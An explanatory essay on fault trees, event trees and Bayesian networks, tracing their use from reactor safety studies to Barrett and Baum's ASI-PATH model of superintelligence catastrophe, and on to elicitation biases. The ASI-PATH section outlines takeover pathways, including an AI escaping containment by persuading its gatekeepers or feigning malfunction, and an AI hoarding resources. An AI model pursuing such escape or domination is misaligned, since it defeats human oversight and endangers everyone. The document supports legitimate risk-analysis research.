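# Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks for modelling catastrophes

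## What are fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks, and why apply them to catastrophes?

Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks are diagrams that risk analysts use to work out how an accident could happen and how probable it is. Engineers developed fault trees and event trees for missiles and nuclear reactors. Bayesian networks came from research on how computers can reason with uncertain information. A few researchers now apply all three to global catastrophes, mainly nuclear war and catastrophes that advanced AI might cause.

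Most everyday risks can be estimated without these diagrams, by counting past cases. Around 1970, car accidents killed about 55,000 Americans a year, or one person in 4,000, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) uses that figure to explain what a risk is. The study itself was about reactor meltdowns, and there were none to count. Commercial reactors of the relevant kind had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) without melting any fuel. This was only weak evidence that meltdowns are rare. Even if the true rate were one meltdown in every 70 reactor-years, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 200 reactor-years, and at that rate a country with 1,000 reactors would have about 14 meltdowns a year. The risk of a global catastrophe is even harder to estimate by counting, because there is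 only one world to observe.

Analysts can estimate the probability of a catastrophe by breaking it into smaller events. For example, there were no statistics on meltdowns, but there were plenty on pumps, valves and operator mistakes. If a meltdown requires certain of these failures to happen together, analysts can calculate the probability of a meltdown from the probabilities of the individual failures. This works only if they have found all the important combinations and understood how the parts affect one another.

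### One water heater, three diagrams

Bell Laboratories used a household water heater to explain fault trees in 1963, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021). A heater also works well as an example for event trees and Bayesian networks. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose a water heater's tank bursts if the water overheats and the relief valve, which should let the pressure out, is stuck. Over their working lives, 5% of heaters overheat and 10% have a stuck valve.

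To draw a **fault tree**, the analyst starts with the burst, called the top event, and works backward to its causes. A burst requires both overheating and a stuck valve, so these are joined by an AND gate, which needs all its inputs. Overheating can result from a jammed thermostat or a wiring fault, so these are joined by an OR gate, which needs at least one. The events at the bottom of the tree, which the analyst does not break down further, are called basic events. If overheating and a stuck valve are independent, the probability of a burst is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or one heater in 200.

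An **event tree** works forward from an initiating event, here the overheating, to its possible outcomes. The valve either opens (0.9) or stays shut (0.1). If it stays shut, the tank bursts, and either someone is nearby (say 0.2) or nobody is (0.8). Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.045 for a harmless release of steam, 0.004 for a burst with nobody nearby and 0.001 for a burst with someone nearby. These add up to 0.05, the probability of overheating.

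For a **Bayesian network** the analyst draws the variables as nodes and joins them with arrows, never letting the arrows form a loop. Each variable gets a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the variables that point to it. Overheating and the stuck valve both point to the burst. The network also has an obvious place for something that the trees above left out: hard water. Limescale coats the thermostat and also jams the valve, so hard water points to both. Suppose a quarter of homes have hard water. Among 10,000 homes the counts might be these:

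| | Hard water | Soft water | All homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 |
| Heater overheats | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Valve is stuck | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Both, so the tank bursts | 119 | 3 | 122 |

The totals still show 5% overheating and 10% stuck valves, exactly as before. Yet 122 tanks burst, where the fault tree predicted 50.

The reason lies in the difference between a plain probability and a conditional one. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is the case. The probability of a stuck valve is 10%, but the probability of a stuck valve given overheating is 122 out of 500, or 24.4%, because overheating is a sign of hard water. The rule that always holds is

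P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Two events are independent when learning of one does not change the probability of the other. The analyst can multiply P(A) by P(B), instead of by P(B given A), only if the events are independent. The events here are not independent because hard water is a common cause, a single factor that makes several events more likely at once.

An event tree also gives the correct answer if the analyst writes 0.244 at the valve, and a careful analyst can include limescale at the bottom of the fault tree. The network's advantage is that it shows the dependence explicitly. It also lets the analyst reason from effect to cause. A plumber who finds a stuck valve can infer that the probability that the house has hard water rises from 25% to 85%, and that this heater's chance of overheating rises from 5% to 12.2%.

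### Probability when there is nothing to count

In the heater example, a probability is a share of a large number of heaters. A 2% probability of nuclear war is usually interpreted as a degree of belief instead, because there is no large number of Earths of which 2% suffer one. Someone who gives 2% is as confident of a nuclear war as of drawing the one red ball from an urn of fifty balls. Degrees of belief follow the same arithmetic as shares, including for conditional probabilities, so the same diagrams can represent them.

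Garrick (2014), in *PRA-based risk management*, recalls an early objection to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in the nuclear industry, which was that the necessary data did not exist and the plants were too complex. He attributes this objection to people seeing the world statistically rather than probabilistically. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), some specialists refused to give any probability for a 1957 government report on reactor accidents, because they thought doing so would support the idea that anybody could know it.

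Their worry is reasonable, since a number can look equally precise whether it rests on data from ten thousand pumps or on a hunch. But a degree of belief should change with the evidence. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*, treat an expert's judgement as a prior, meaning a starting probability that analysts revise as observations come in. Even uneventful years can count as observations, if a hypothesis implied that something should have happened by now. Barrett and Baum also assign a probability to the proposition that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI with an intelligence vastly exceeding that of humans across a broad range of domains, is possible in principle. ASI either is possible or is not, so this probability expresses uncertainty about which is true rather than how often something happens.

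### From missiles to reactors

Fault trees began with the Minuteman, an American intercontinental missile. The Air Force wanted to know the probability of an inadvertent launch, an event it had never seen. Boeing, which applied the method to the missile, credits Bell Telephone Laboratories with conceiving fault trees in 1962. Ericson (1999) names H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell and dates their work to around 1961. According to Wellock, they combined decision trees with Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false statements, so that an engineer could draw chains of failing parts in standard symbols and use the drawings for calculations.

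Reactor regulators needed such a method. For an unpublished 1965 update of the 1957 report, the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US regulator, obtained two estimates of the probability of a major accident. The first relied on the limited operating experience available and showed only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. The second combined judgement with failure data and put the probability between one in a hundred million and one in ten thousand trillion. The estimates differed by up to thirteen orders of magnitude, and Wellock reports that the regulatory staff judged them useless.

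In 1972 the Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to do better. The resulting *Reactor Safety Study*, known to specialists as WASH-1400, used event trees. An encyclopedic entry hosted by EPFL, the Swiss technical university, traces the name to this study but says that British reactor designers were using the method in 1968. According to the entry, Rasmussen's team needed an alternative because its fault trees had grown too large. An appendix to the study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), gives a slightly different reason, which is that analysts needed a precise way to record each sequence of events after a failure and relate its probability to its consequences. They adapted the decision trees used in business schools, and changed the name because an automated safety system makes few decisions.

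The appendix works through a break in a cooling pipe. Five safety functions then matter: stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core, removing radioactivity from the air inside the containment building, removing heat from the building, and keeping the building intact. Each succeeds or fails, so the full tree has 2⁵ = 32 paths. Many of these paths are meaningless. For a later version, the analysts left out the first function and split core cooling into an early and a late phase, which again gave 32 paths. If early cooling fails, the core melts whether or not late cooling works, so the tree needs no fork for late cooling after that failure. A melted core will also eventually breach the containment, so the fork for containment is unnecessary there too. Removing such forks left 12 paths.

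Each remaining fork needed a branch probability, but nobody had records of how often a complete emergency cooling system fails. The team therefore made the failure of each system the top event of its own fault tree, and worked down to pumps, pipes, valves, operating errors and maintenance errors, for which it did have data. Wellock calls this integration of fault trees and event trees the study's key innovation. Students still learn this method. Borrelli (2015), in *Event trees*, tells analysts to use a fault tree to calculate any failure probability they cannot obtain for an event tree.

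The team recognised the hard-water problem and warned in the appendix that the form of an event tree does not imply that the failures in it are independent. Four of the safety functions depended on electric power, so the analysts gave the loss of power a separate path, the thirteenth. In one reactor type, three systems for pumping in water drew on the same storage tank. The tank appeared in each system's fault tree, and combining the trees showed that its failure could affect all three systems.

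The results surprised even Rasmussen. Regulators had long described a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event, but the 1974 draft put the probability at one in 17,000. Small leaks, human error and common causes contributed more to the risk than the giant pipe rupture that engineers had designed reactors to withstand. Criticism of the study's calculations led the Commission to withdraw part of its endorsement in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down after mechanical failure and human error caused a small loss of coolant to escalate. One accident can't confirm a probability, but this one suggested that the trees had identified the right kind of accident.

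The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s as a language for probabilistic reasoning. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, they appeal to risk analysts because they make conditional dependencies explicit and let analysts update an estimate as new evidence arrives. But someone has to supply the conditional probabilities, and there can be many. A yes-or-no variable that depends directly on ten other yes-or-no variables needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them.

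### What counts as a risk

In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick published a definition of risk that fits all of these models. It consists of three questions, which Bartel gives as what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. An answer to all three is a triplet of scenario, probability and consequence, and a risk is the complete list of such triplets. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to AI.

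The definition distinguishes between risks that have the same expected toll. A certain loss of one life and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million lives have the same expected toll, but few people regard them as the same risk. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer had already proposed a safety limit that required disproportionately low probabilities for the largest accidents, because he believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. An event tree gives the triplets almost directly, since each path is a scenario with a probability and an end state. In a fault tree, the analyst first fixes the consequence as the top event, then looks for the scenarios that lead to it.

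### The step to global catastrophes

Barrett and Baum, of the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, proposed using both fault trees and event trees for artificial superintelligence (ASI). Their fault tree works backward from a catastrophe that an ASI causes in pursuit of its goals. They developed this design at length in a model called ASI-PATH. Their event trees work forward from the current state of the world, and one has a branch for each year from 2015 to 2100 in which the decisive breakthrough might come.

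In the reactor study, an event tree began with a failure, and fault trees supplied the probabilities at its branches. Barrett and Baum's event tree instead begins today, before anything has failed, and estimates when a dangerous technology might exist. Their fault tree covers how that technology could then lead to catastrophe. They need the event tree because they think safety measures must be in place before ASI arrives, and a plain fault tree doesn't include timing, so it is poor at showing which comes first.

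The main weakness in applying these methods to ASI is the lack of data. Rasmussen's team could look up how often valves stick, but Barrett and Baum expect no empirical data for large portions of an ASI model, which leaves expert judgement. Jackson and colleagues also object that the classical methods assume analysts can identify the ways a system might fail in advance, which is a poor assumption for AI systems that operate in open-ended environments.

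Barrett and Baum begin their case for trying anyway with how people judge such risks without a model. They cite research showing that people who think of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur tend to lower their estimate of the future risk, while people who think of it as a disaster that almost happened tend to raise it. An analyst placing the same near miss in a tree must at least say which safeguards failed and which one held.

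## How is a fault tree built backward from a catastrophe?

Engineers at first considered drawing fault trees an art. After about fifteen years of practice they had a set of rules, which Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote down in *Fault Tree Handbook* for the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls the earlier handbook the leading technical source on how to do the analysis. The rules are about pumps and relays, but most also work for catastrophes.

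### Drawing the tree

The analyst begins by defining the top event. A definition that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, and one that is too specific makes it miss too much. One example from Vesely and colleagues is a commercial airliner crash that kills several hundred people. They also require each event's description to state what goes wrong and when. For a catastrophe, "when" means a period, because a 5% chance per year is a far greater risk than a 5% chance per century. "A nuclear disaster" is too vague to be a top event, but "a nuclear explosion kills more than a million people before 2050" would do.

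Next, the analyst asks what is immediately necessary and sufficient for the top event. Vesely and colleagues explain "immediately" with a signal that passes through several parts of a system, which they say could be a chain of command in a company. Suppose a director gives an order to two managers, either of whom can pass it to a supervisor, who passes it to a worker. The top event is that the worker gets no order. The immediate cause is that the supervisor gave no order, either because the supervisor never got it or because the supervisor got it and did not pass it on, perhaps having forgotten. If the analyst skipped this step and wrote "the supervisor got no order" as the cause, the tree would leave out the second possibility.

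The example also shows how to choose gates. Either of the supervisor's two failures is enough, so they go under an OR gate. The supervisor never gets the order only if both managers fail to pass it on, so their failures go under an AND gate.

In a correct tree, the inputs to an OR gate are more specific versions of the output, while the inputs to an AND gate are different events that jointly cause it. For example, "the valve is closed because of human error" is a version of "the valve is closed". Vesely and colleagues use this distinction to find mistakes. Suppose an analyst puts "a laboratory makes a dangerous virus" directly under an OR gate for "a dangerous virus spreads". Making the virus is a cause of its spread, not a version of it. The virus also has to get out of the laboratory, so the tree is missing an AND gate that joins the two events.

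Under another rule, known as "no miracles", the analyst may not assume that a component will happen to fail in a way that interrupts the sequence of events. But if something, such as a safeguard, would stop the sequence by working normally, the tree must include its failure under an AND gate.

The analyst then treats each cause as a new top event and repeats the procedure. If the aim is to calculate a probability, Vesely and colleagues recommend stopping at failures for which data can be obtained. For a catastrophe there may be no such data, in which case the analyst stops where an expert can give a reasonable judgement. The analyst leaves some events undeveloped because they matter little or nobody knows enough about them. The finished tree contains only the causes that the analyst considers most credible.

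For example, the top event might be a global catastrophe caused by a particular new technology within a stated period. It has three immediate causes, each necessary and together sufficient: the technology exists, somebody misuses it or has an accident with it, and the safeguards fail.

```
Catastrophe within the period
└─ AND
   ├─ A: the technology exists (0.4)
   ├─ B: misuse or accident
   │  └─ OR
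   │     ├─ B1: misuse (0.1)
   │     └─ B2: accident (0.2)
   └─ D: the safeguards fail (0.5)
```

Misuse requires the technology to exist, so 0.1 is the probability of misuse given that it exists. The probabilities 0.2 and 0.5 are also conditional on the technology existing. Otherwise, the example assumes that the basic events are independent, although real ones often are not.

### From the tree to a probability

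For independent inputs with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the two gates have these formulas:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula is 1 minus the probability that none of the inputs occurs. In the example, the probability of neither misuse nor accident is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the probability of at least one of them is 0.28. The AND gate then gives 0.4 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.056, or 5.6%.

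Analysts often calculate the top event in another way, using minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a smallest set of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event. To find these sets, the analyst writes the tree as algebra, with multiplication for "and" and addition for "or":

A × (B1 + B2) × D = A × B1 × D + A × B2 × D

The example therefore has two minimal cut sets, one with misuse and one with an accident. All four basic events together would also cause the catastrophe, but they are not a minimal cut set because the catastrophe would still happen without B1 or without B2.

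The probability of the cut set with misuse is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.02, and that of the cut set with an accident is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04. Their sum is 0.06, slightly more than the exact answer of 0.056, because it counts some cases twice. Imagine 1,000 worlds in the same situation. Misuse leads to catastrophe in 20 of them, and an accident does in 40. But 4 worlds are in both groups, so only 56 have a catastrophe.

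Adding the probabilities of the cut sets and ignoring their overlap is called the rare-event approximation. According to Vesely and colleagues, it is accurate to within about 10% for probabilities below 0.1, and any error overstates the risk. Here the estimate is about 7% too high. They recommend the approximation because large trees can have millions of cut sets. One tree with 299 basic events had more than 64 million. The approximation lets the analyst add up only the most probable ones.

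The approximation is less suitable when the events are not rare. If the technology were certain to exist, the safeguards were certain to fail, and misuse and accident had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the sum would be 1.3, which can't be a probability. The exact answer would be 0.88.

Applying the OR formula to the cut sets does not give the exact answer either. In the original example, it gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.0592. The formula requires independent inputs, but both cut sets contain A and D. If the misuse cut set occurs, the technology exists and the safeguards have failed, so the accident cut set becomes much more likely.

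The cut sets can also be used to measure how important each basic event is. Vesely and colleagues do this by adding the probabilities of all cut sets containing the event and dividing by the probability of the top event. With a top-event probability of 0.06, the importance of misuse is 0.02/0.06, or one third, and that of an accident is two thirds. The technology and the failure of safeguards each have an importance of 1 because they are in every cut set. An event's importance is roughly the probability that it was among the causes, given that the catastrophe has happened.

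A decision-maker would also want to know how much the risk would fall if each event were less likely. Halving the probability that safeguards fail would halve the risk, from 5.6% to 2.8%. Halving the probability of an accident would reduce it to 3.8%, and halving the probability of misuse only to 4.8%. The tree does not include the costs of these improvements, so preventing misuse might still be the best choice.

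The decimal places in a fault tree's probabilities are not very reliable. Vesely and colleagues wrote that "extreme precision is not required (and is not believed!)" even for reactor trees, where they had failure records for the pumps.

### ASI-PATH, a tree built from published arguments

Engineers cannot take a superintelligence apart to see how it fails, so Barrett and Baum (2017; preprint April 2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built their tree from arguments that other researchers had published. Their main sources were the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Seth Baum*, Baum thinks that some ideas and relevant evidence about superintelligence exist but are scattered. His team collects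 and organizes them, including the uncertainties.

The tree covers one kind of scenario. People build a seed AI, which can improve itself or create better successors, and these do the same in turn until the process, called a takeoff, leads to an ASI. The ASI then gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world completely, and uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe. The tree excludes catastrophes in which people do harm with weaker AI, so its probability would not be the total risk from AI.

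The top event is less precise than the rules for reactors require. Barrett and Baum specify no time period, and they deliberately leave open what counts as a major global catastrophe, because this depends on moral questions such as the value of future generations. They assume only that an ASI that could dominate the world is not a catastrophe merely because it exists, an assumption they call contestable and do not advocate. Somebody who rejected it could remove half the tree, since the catastrophe would then happen as soon as humans lost control, however well the ASI behaved.

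The top three layers look like this:

```
An ASI causes a global catastrophe
└─ AND
   ├─ An ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ Superintelligence from a takeoff is possible
   │     ├─ Humans create a seed AI
   │     └─ Containment fails
   └─ The ASI's actions are unsafe
      └─ AND
         ├─ Human attempts to make its goals safe fail
         ├─ The AI does not make its own goals safe
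         └─ Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely
```

All six conditions in the third layer must hold for the catastrophe to occur.

#### How an ASI could gain control

Researchers disagree about whether a takeoff to superintelligence is possible. Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors argue that it is far from certain that humans could ever create AI with human-level intelligence, or that such an AI could create a more intelligent one. In an abstract of their paper, Bringsjord (2011) describes belief in the Singularity, the expected explosion of machine intelligence, as fideistic, or based on faith. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that the general intelligence of AI will grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement and cause a discontinuity in human history. The fault tree doesn't require a claim that strong,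 because a slow takeoff would also satisfy the condition, and one might still be possible even if Thorstad is right.

Barrett and Baum list several routes to a seed AI, most of them from Bostrom. The seed might be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), at least as capable as humans in all respects, which could arise from a network of AIs. It might be a specialist that is excellent at programming and AI research but below human level at most other things. It might be "neuromorphic" (partly modelled on the human brain), or it might imitate a whole brain. Any one of these routes is enough, but imitating a whole brain takes three steps that must all succeed: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model, and running the model. The tree also has branches for "other" designs that nobody has described yet.

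The date when the seed AI is built affects other parts of the tree. Some researchers think an early seed AI would run on slower hardware and so take off more slowly, which would make it easier to contain. But an early date would also leave less time to work out how to make its goals safe.

Containment means any measure that stops an ASI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. One kind limits the takeoff, so that the AI never becomes superintelligent. A takeoff can be hard, meaning too fast for humans to intervene, or soft, which gives them time. Either could result from more hardware, faster hardware or better software, so the limits can fail in six ways. The other kind contains the ASI once it exists. This can fail because the developers never tried it or because the ASI escapes. Bostrom suggests that an ASI might escape by persuading its gatekeepers to let it out or by pretending to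 malfunction.

Barrett and Baum are inconsistent about how these two kinds of failure combine. They first write that containment fails if either the takeoff limits or the containment of the ASI fails, but then restate this as requiring both to fail. The restatement must be correct, because an ASI that has taken off may still be securely contained. If each kind of measure independently had a 50% chance of failing, an OR gate would give a 75% chance that containment fails, and an AND gate would give 25%.

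#### Whether its goals would be safe

Two main camps disagree about how humans could make the ASI's goals safe. One wants researchers to prove mathematically, before launch, that the safety measures are correct, for example that the AI will keep its goals as it improves itself. Such a proof would give high confidence but not certainty, and it could delay the launch. The other camp, represented by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, would train the AI during its takeoff with rewards and punishments, somewhat as parents raise a child. Such training might allow an earlier launch, which could matter in a race between projects, but it is impossible in a hard takeoff. Supporters of proof reply that designers may wrongly believe that goals that look safe in training will stay safe elsewhere.

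The tree has three branches, one for each approach considered and one for any other approach. An approach can fail because nobody tries it, its theory is wrong, programmers implement it badly, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can occur before or during the takeoff, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 basic events.

Barrett and Baum also drew this part a second time, organised by safety measures. Designers can build four kinds of measure into the seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to training, and anything else that might help. They can also take measures during the takeoff. Because nobody knows whether one successful measure would be enough or all of them are necessary, Barrett and Baum marked two gates "AND/OR?". If one is enough, the failures belong under an AND gate, since every measure must fail before the goals become unsafe, but if all are necessary,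 they belong under an OR gate.

The result depends heavily on these question marks. Suppose that each of the four built-in measures has a 50% chance of failing, as do the measures during takeoff taken together, and that all five fail independently. With two AND gates, the probability of unsafe goals is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. With two OR gates, it is about 97%. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each combination of gates its own probability. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average is exactly 50%, but this average doesn't show that the individual results range from about 3% to 97%.

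Even if humans fail to make an AI's goals safe, the AI might do so itself. Some researchers have suggested that sufficiently intelligent minds would become altruistic and cooperative, partly for game-theoretic reasons. Others, including Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, consider catastrophe likely unless people make a serious effort to prevent it. Omohundro gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to play chess well, which might hoard the world's resources to play even better.

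The last condition is that nothing deters the ASI. Deterring it would mean convincing it that causing a catastrophe is against its own interests. Bostrom argues that nobody could deter an ASI with a decisive strategic advantage. Analysts who agree with him can set the probability of this condition to 1, so that it has no effect on the calculation, while others can use the same tree with a lower probability.

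### Five ways to intervene

Barrett and Baum added five interventions to the tree, drawing heavily on Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey. Each is a decision node, which represents a choice people can make. An arrow from a decision node to a basic event means the choice changes that event's probability. Trees with such nodes are partly influence diagrams, a kind of Bayesian network for decisions.

| Intervention | What it acts on | A difficulty |
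|---|---|---|
| Boards that review risky research projects | Every route to a seed AI, and the creation of an ASI without containment | Secret or foreign projects may escape review |
| Encouraging research into safety | All 30 ways in which attempts at safe goals can fail | People must know which research reduces the risk |
| Enhancing human abilities | The three kinds of soft takeoff | The technology may come too late, and enhanced humans may themselves build an unsafe ASI |
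| Confining the AI | The ASI's escape from containment | The ASI may find a way out that the designers did not foresee |
| Using AIs to stop other AIs | The ASI's escape from containment | The first powerful AI may have to be designed for this task |

The review boards have a precedent in the US Department of Health and Human Services, which examines dangerous biomedical research before deciding whether to fund it. The tree has a separate arrow from the boards to each route to a seed AI, because a board may be more effective against some routes than others. Barrett and Baum suggest that a board could more easily stop a neuromorphic AI, which might need a large dedicated project, than an AI that emerged from the internet. A single arrow to "humans create a seed AI" would not show this difference.

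### A tree without probabilities

Barrett and Baum did not give probabilities for any part of their model. They considered many of the values highly uncertain and thought estimating them rigorously would take much more research. The field was also young, and they expected the model's structure to change, so they called it version 1.0.

The tree's size is another obstacle. The version with 30 ways to fail at safe goals has about 50 basic events. Suppose that containment fails only if both kinds of measure fail, and that goals are unsafe only if all three approaches fail. Then there are 7 ways to get a seed AI, 6 × 2 = 12 ways for containment to fail and 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ways for all three approaches to fail. Multiplying these gives 84,000 minimal cut sets.

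An analyst can learn a lot about a reactor without any data by counting the events in each cut set. If every component fails about once in a thousand times, a cut set with one event has a probability of about one in a thousand, and one with two events about one in a million. The smallest cut sets are therefore usually the most important, and engineers may require that no single failure can disable the system. This shortcut does not work for ASI-PATH, whose cut sets each contain at least nine events. A cut set that large would be negligible in a reactor, but if all nine events had a probability of 90%, their joint probability would still be 39%.

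The tree is still useful without numbers. Since all six conditions are necessary, reliably preventing any one of them would prevent this kind of catastrophe. People who disagree about the overall risk can also use the tree to find which condition they disagree about. For example, someone who expects intelligent machines to become altruistic may agree with Omohundro about the other five conditions. Barrett and Baum also want to use the tree to choose which early developments to watch and which questions to study. They single out the question of which combination of measures would make an ASI's goals safe, which falls in a part of the tree where they could not choose the gates.

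The catastrophe cannot be more probable than its least probable condition, whether or not the conditions are independent. To be consistent, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a takeoff to superintelligence is possible must give this kind of catastrophe a probability of at most 10%, even if they are certain of the other five conditions.

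## What goes wrong in a fault tree?

The example tree gave a 5.6% probability of catastrophe. The arithmetic is correct, but an analyst can follow all the rules for drawing and calculating a fault tree and still get a badly wrong answer. The simplest reason is that the analyst did not think of an important cause.

### Missing causes

If the analyst forgets an input to an OR gate, the calculated probability is too low. If the analyst forgets an input to an AND gate, it is too high. For example, if the catastrophe had a fourth necessary condition, with a probability of 0.5 given the others, the correct answer would be 2.8%.

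*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives examples of causes that experts overlooked. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At Three Mile Island, poorly trained operators in a badly designed control room repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems.

Omissions would matter less if people noticed them when looking at a tree. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether they do, using a tree for a car that will not start. The researchers asked college students how many of every 100 such failures each branch would cause. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus "all other problems". Some students saw a pruned tree that left out three of the six named branches. The researchers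 told all the students that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39.0% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to other problems. Students who saw a tree without those three branches attributed only 14.0% to other problems. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have attributed about 46.8% (39.0% + 7.8%). The researchers repeated the experiment with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

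| Who saw a pruned tree | Missing branches | Expected share for "other" | Actual share for "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students assigned "other" about a third of the probability it should have had, and the mechanics assigned it about half. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. The second result is more worrying for catastrophe models, because analysts usually want the total probability.

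The groups were small, and the expected shares come from other people's answers to the full tree, not from garage records. The experiments therefore show that people's answers depend on which branches they see, but they don't show which version of the tree gives more accurate answers. Later work supports the main finding. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust fully for the missing branches.

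*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations: people do not think of the missing causes (availability), they are unsure what each branch covers (ambiguity), or they trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). The best remedy depends on the explanation. Asking experts to list extra causes before they give numbers should help if the problem is availability, but clearer labels would be better if it is ambiguity.

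Adding a branch for other causes is not enough if its probability is too low. Every tree in the car experiment had such a branch, and the students still underestimated other problems by a factor of three. Suppose an analyst adds "any other cause" to the OR gate in the example tree, next to misuse and accident, and gives it a probability of 0.1. The probability of catastrophe rises from 5.6% to 7.0%. If the analyst has made the same error as the students, the branch's correct probability is 0.3 and the probability of catastrophe is 9.9%. The psychologists could calculate the students' error because they had the full tree, but nobody knows the right factor for a catastrophe.

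Another remedy is for two teams to draw the tree separately. Suppose a team in London finds 20 causes and a team in Tokyo finds 15, of which 10 are also on London's list. The Tokyo team found half of London's causes. If it also found half of all causes, the total is 30. The teams found 25 between them, so about 5 are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many were caught both times.

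This estimate is too optimistic if both teams had the same training and so thought of the same obvious causes. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) notes that many academic communities are so close-knit that even anonymous surveys may not produce independent judgements. Researchers who agree on a model can also disagree about the numbers. The paper describes two estimates of the risk that research on influenza would cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which a laboratory worker catches the virus and biosecurity then fails, but the results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

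### Splitting one cause into many

A more detailed tree helps analysts find missing causes, but it can also make the total probability too high. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a problem with a car to be more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994).

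Their idea is that people judge the probability of a description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Naming the parts of an event, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, tends to increase its support. Suppose "an accident" has a support of 1 and "no accident" has a support of 4. The judged probability of an accident is 1/5, or 20%, as in the example tree. The analyst then asks about "an accident during development, testing or use", and the support rises to 1.5. With no new evidence about accidents, the judged probability becomes 1.5/5.5, or about 27%, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 5.6% to 6.9%.

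Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If listing several ways to avoid an accident raised the support for "no accident" from 4 to 6, the judged probability of an accident would fall to 1/7, or 14%. Fault trees mostly list ways for things to go wrong, so they probably raise the judged probability of an accident. Analysts can counteract this by also asking experts how an accident might be avoided.

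The problem is worse when an OR gate has many inputs. If there are ten independent routes to a catastrophe and each has a probability of 5%, the total is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

An expert might give each of ten routes a 5% probability because 5% seems low, without realising that the total is then 40%. With twenty such routes, the total would be 64%. The 40% could still be right if there really are ten separate routes and each deserves its 5%. But an expert who believes the total is 10% should give each of ten equally likely routes only about 1%.

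A related bias affects how people divide a fixed total among several possibilities. According to *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, they seem to start by giving each listed possibility the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. An even split gives "all other problems" one seventh of the total in the full car tree and one quarter in a pruned tree. One quarter is far below the 47% or 61% the students should have given it, so this bias may explain part of their error. A replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supports the effect but found it depends more on context than the researchers expected.

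Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking has less effect when people estimate frequencies, so analysts might ask "in how many of 100 such worlds would this happen?" This probably won't remove every such bias, because the car experiment also asked for numbers out of 100. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models each judgement mathematically as a mixture of the person's evidence and a prior belief. If that belief is an even split and the analyst can estimate its weight, the analyst can subtract it. A simpler check is to ask some experts about the whole event and others about its parts. If the answers differ, the analyst at least knows that the level of detail is affecting the result.

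### Common causes

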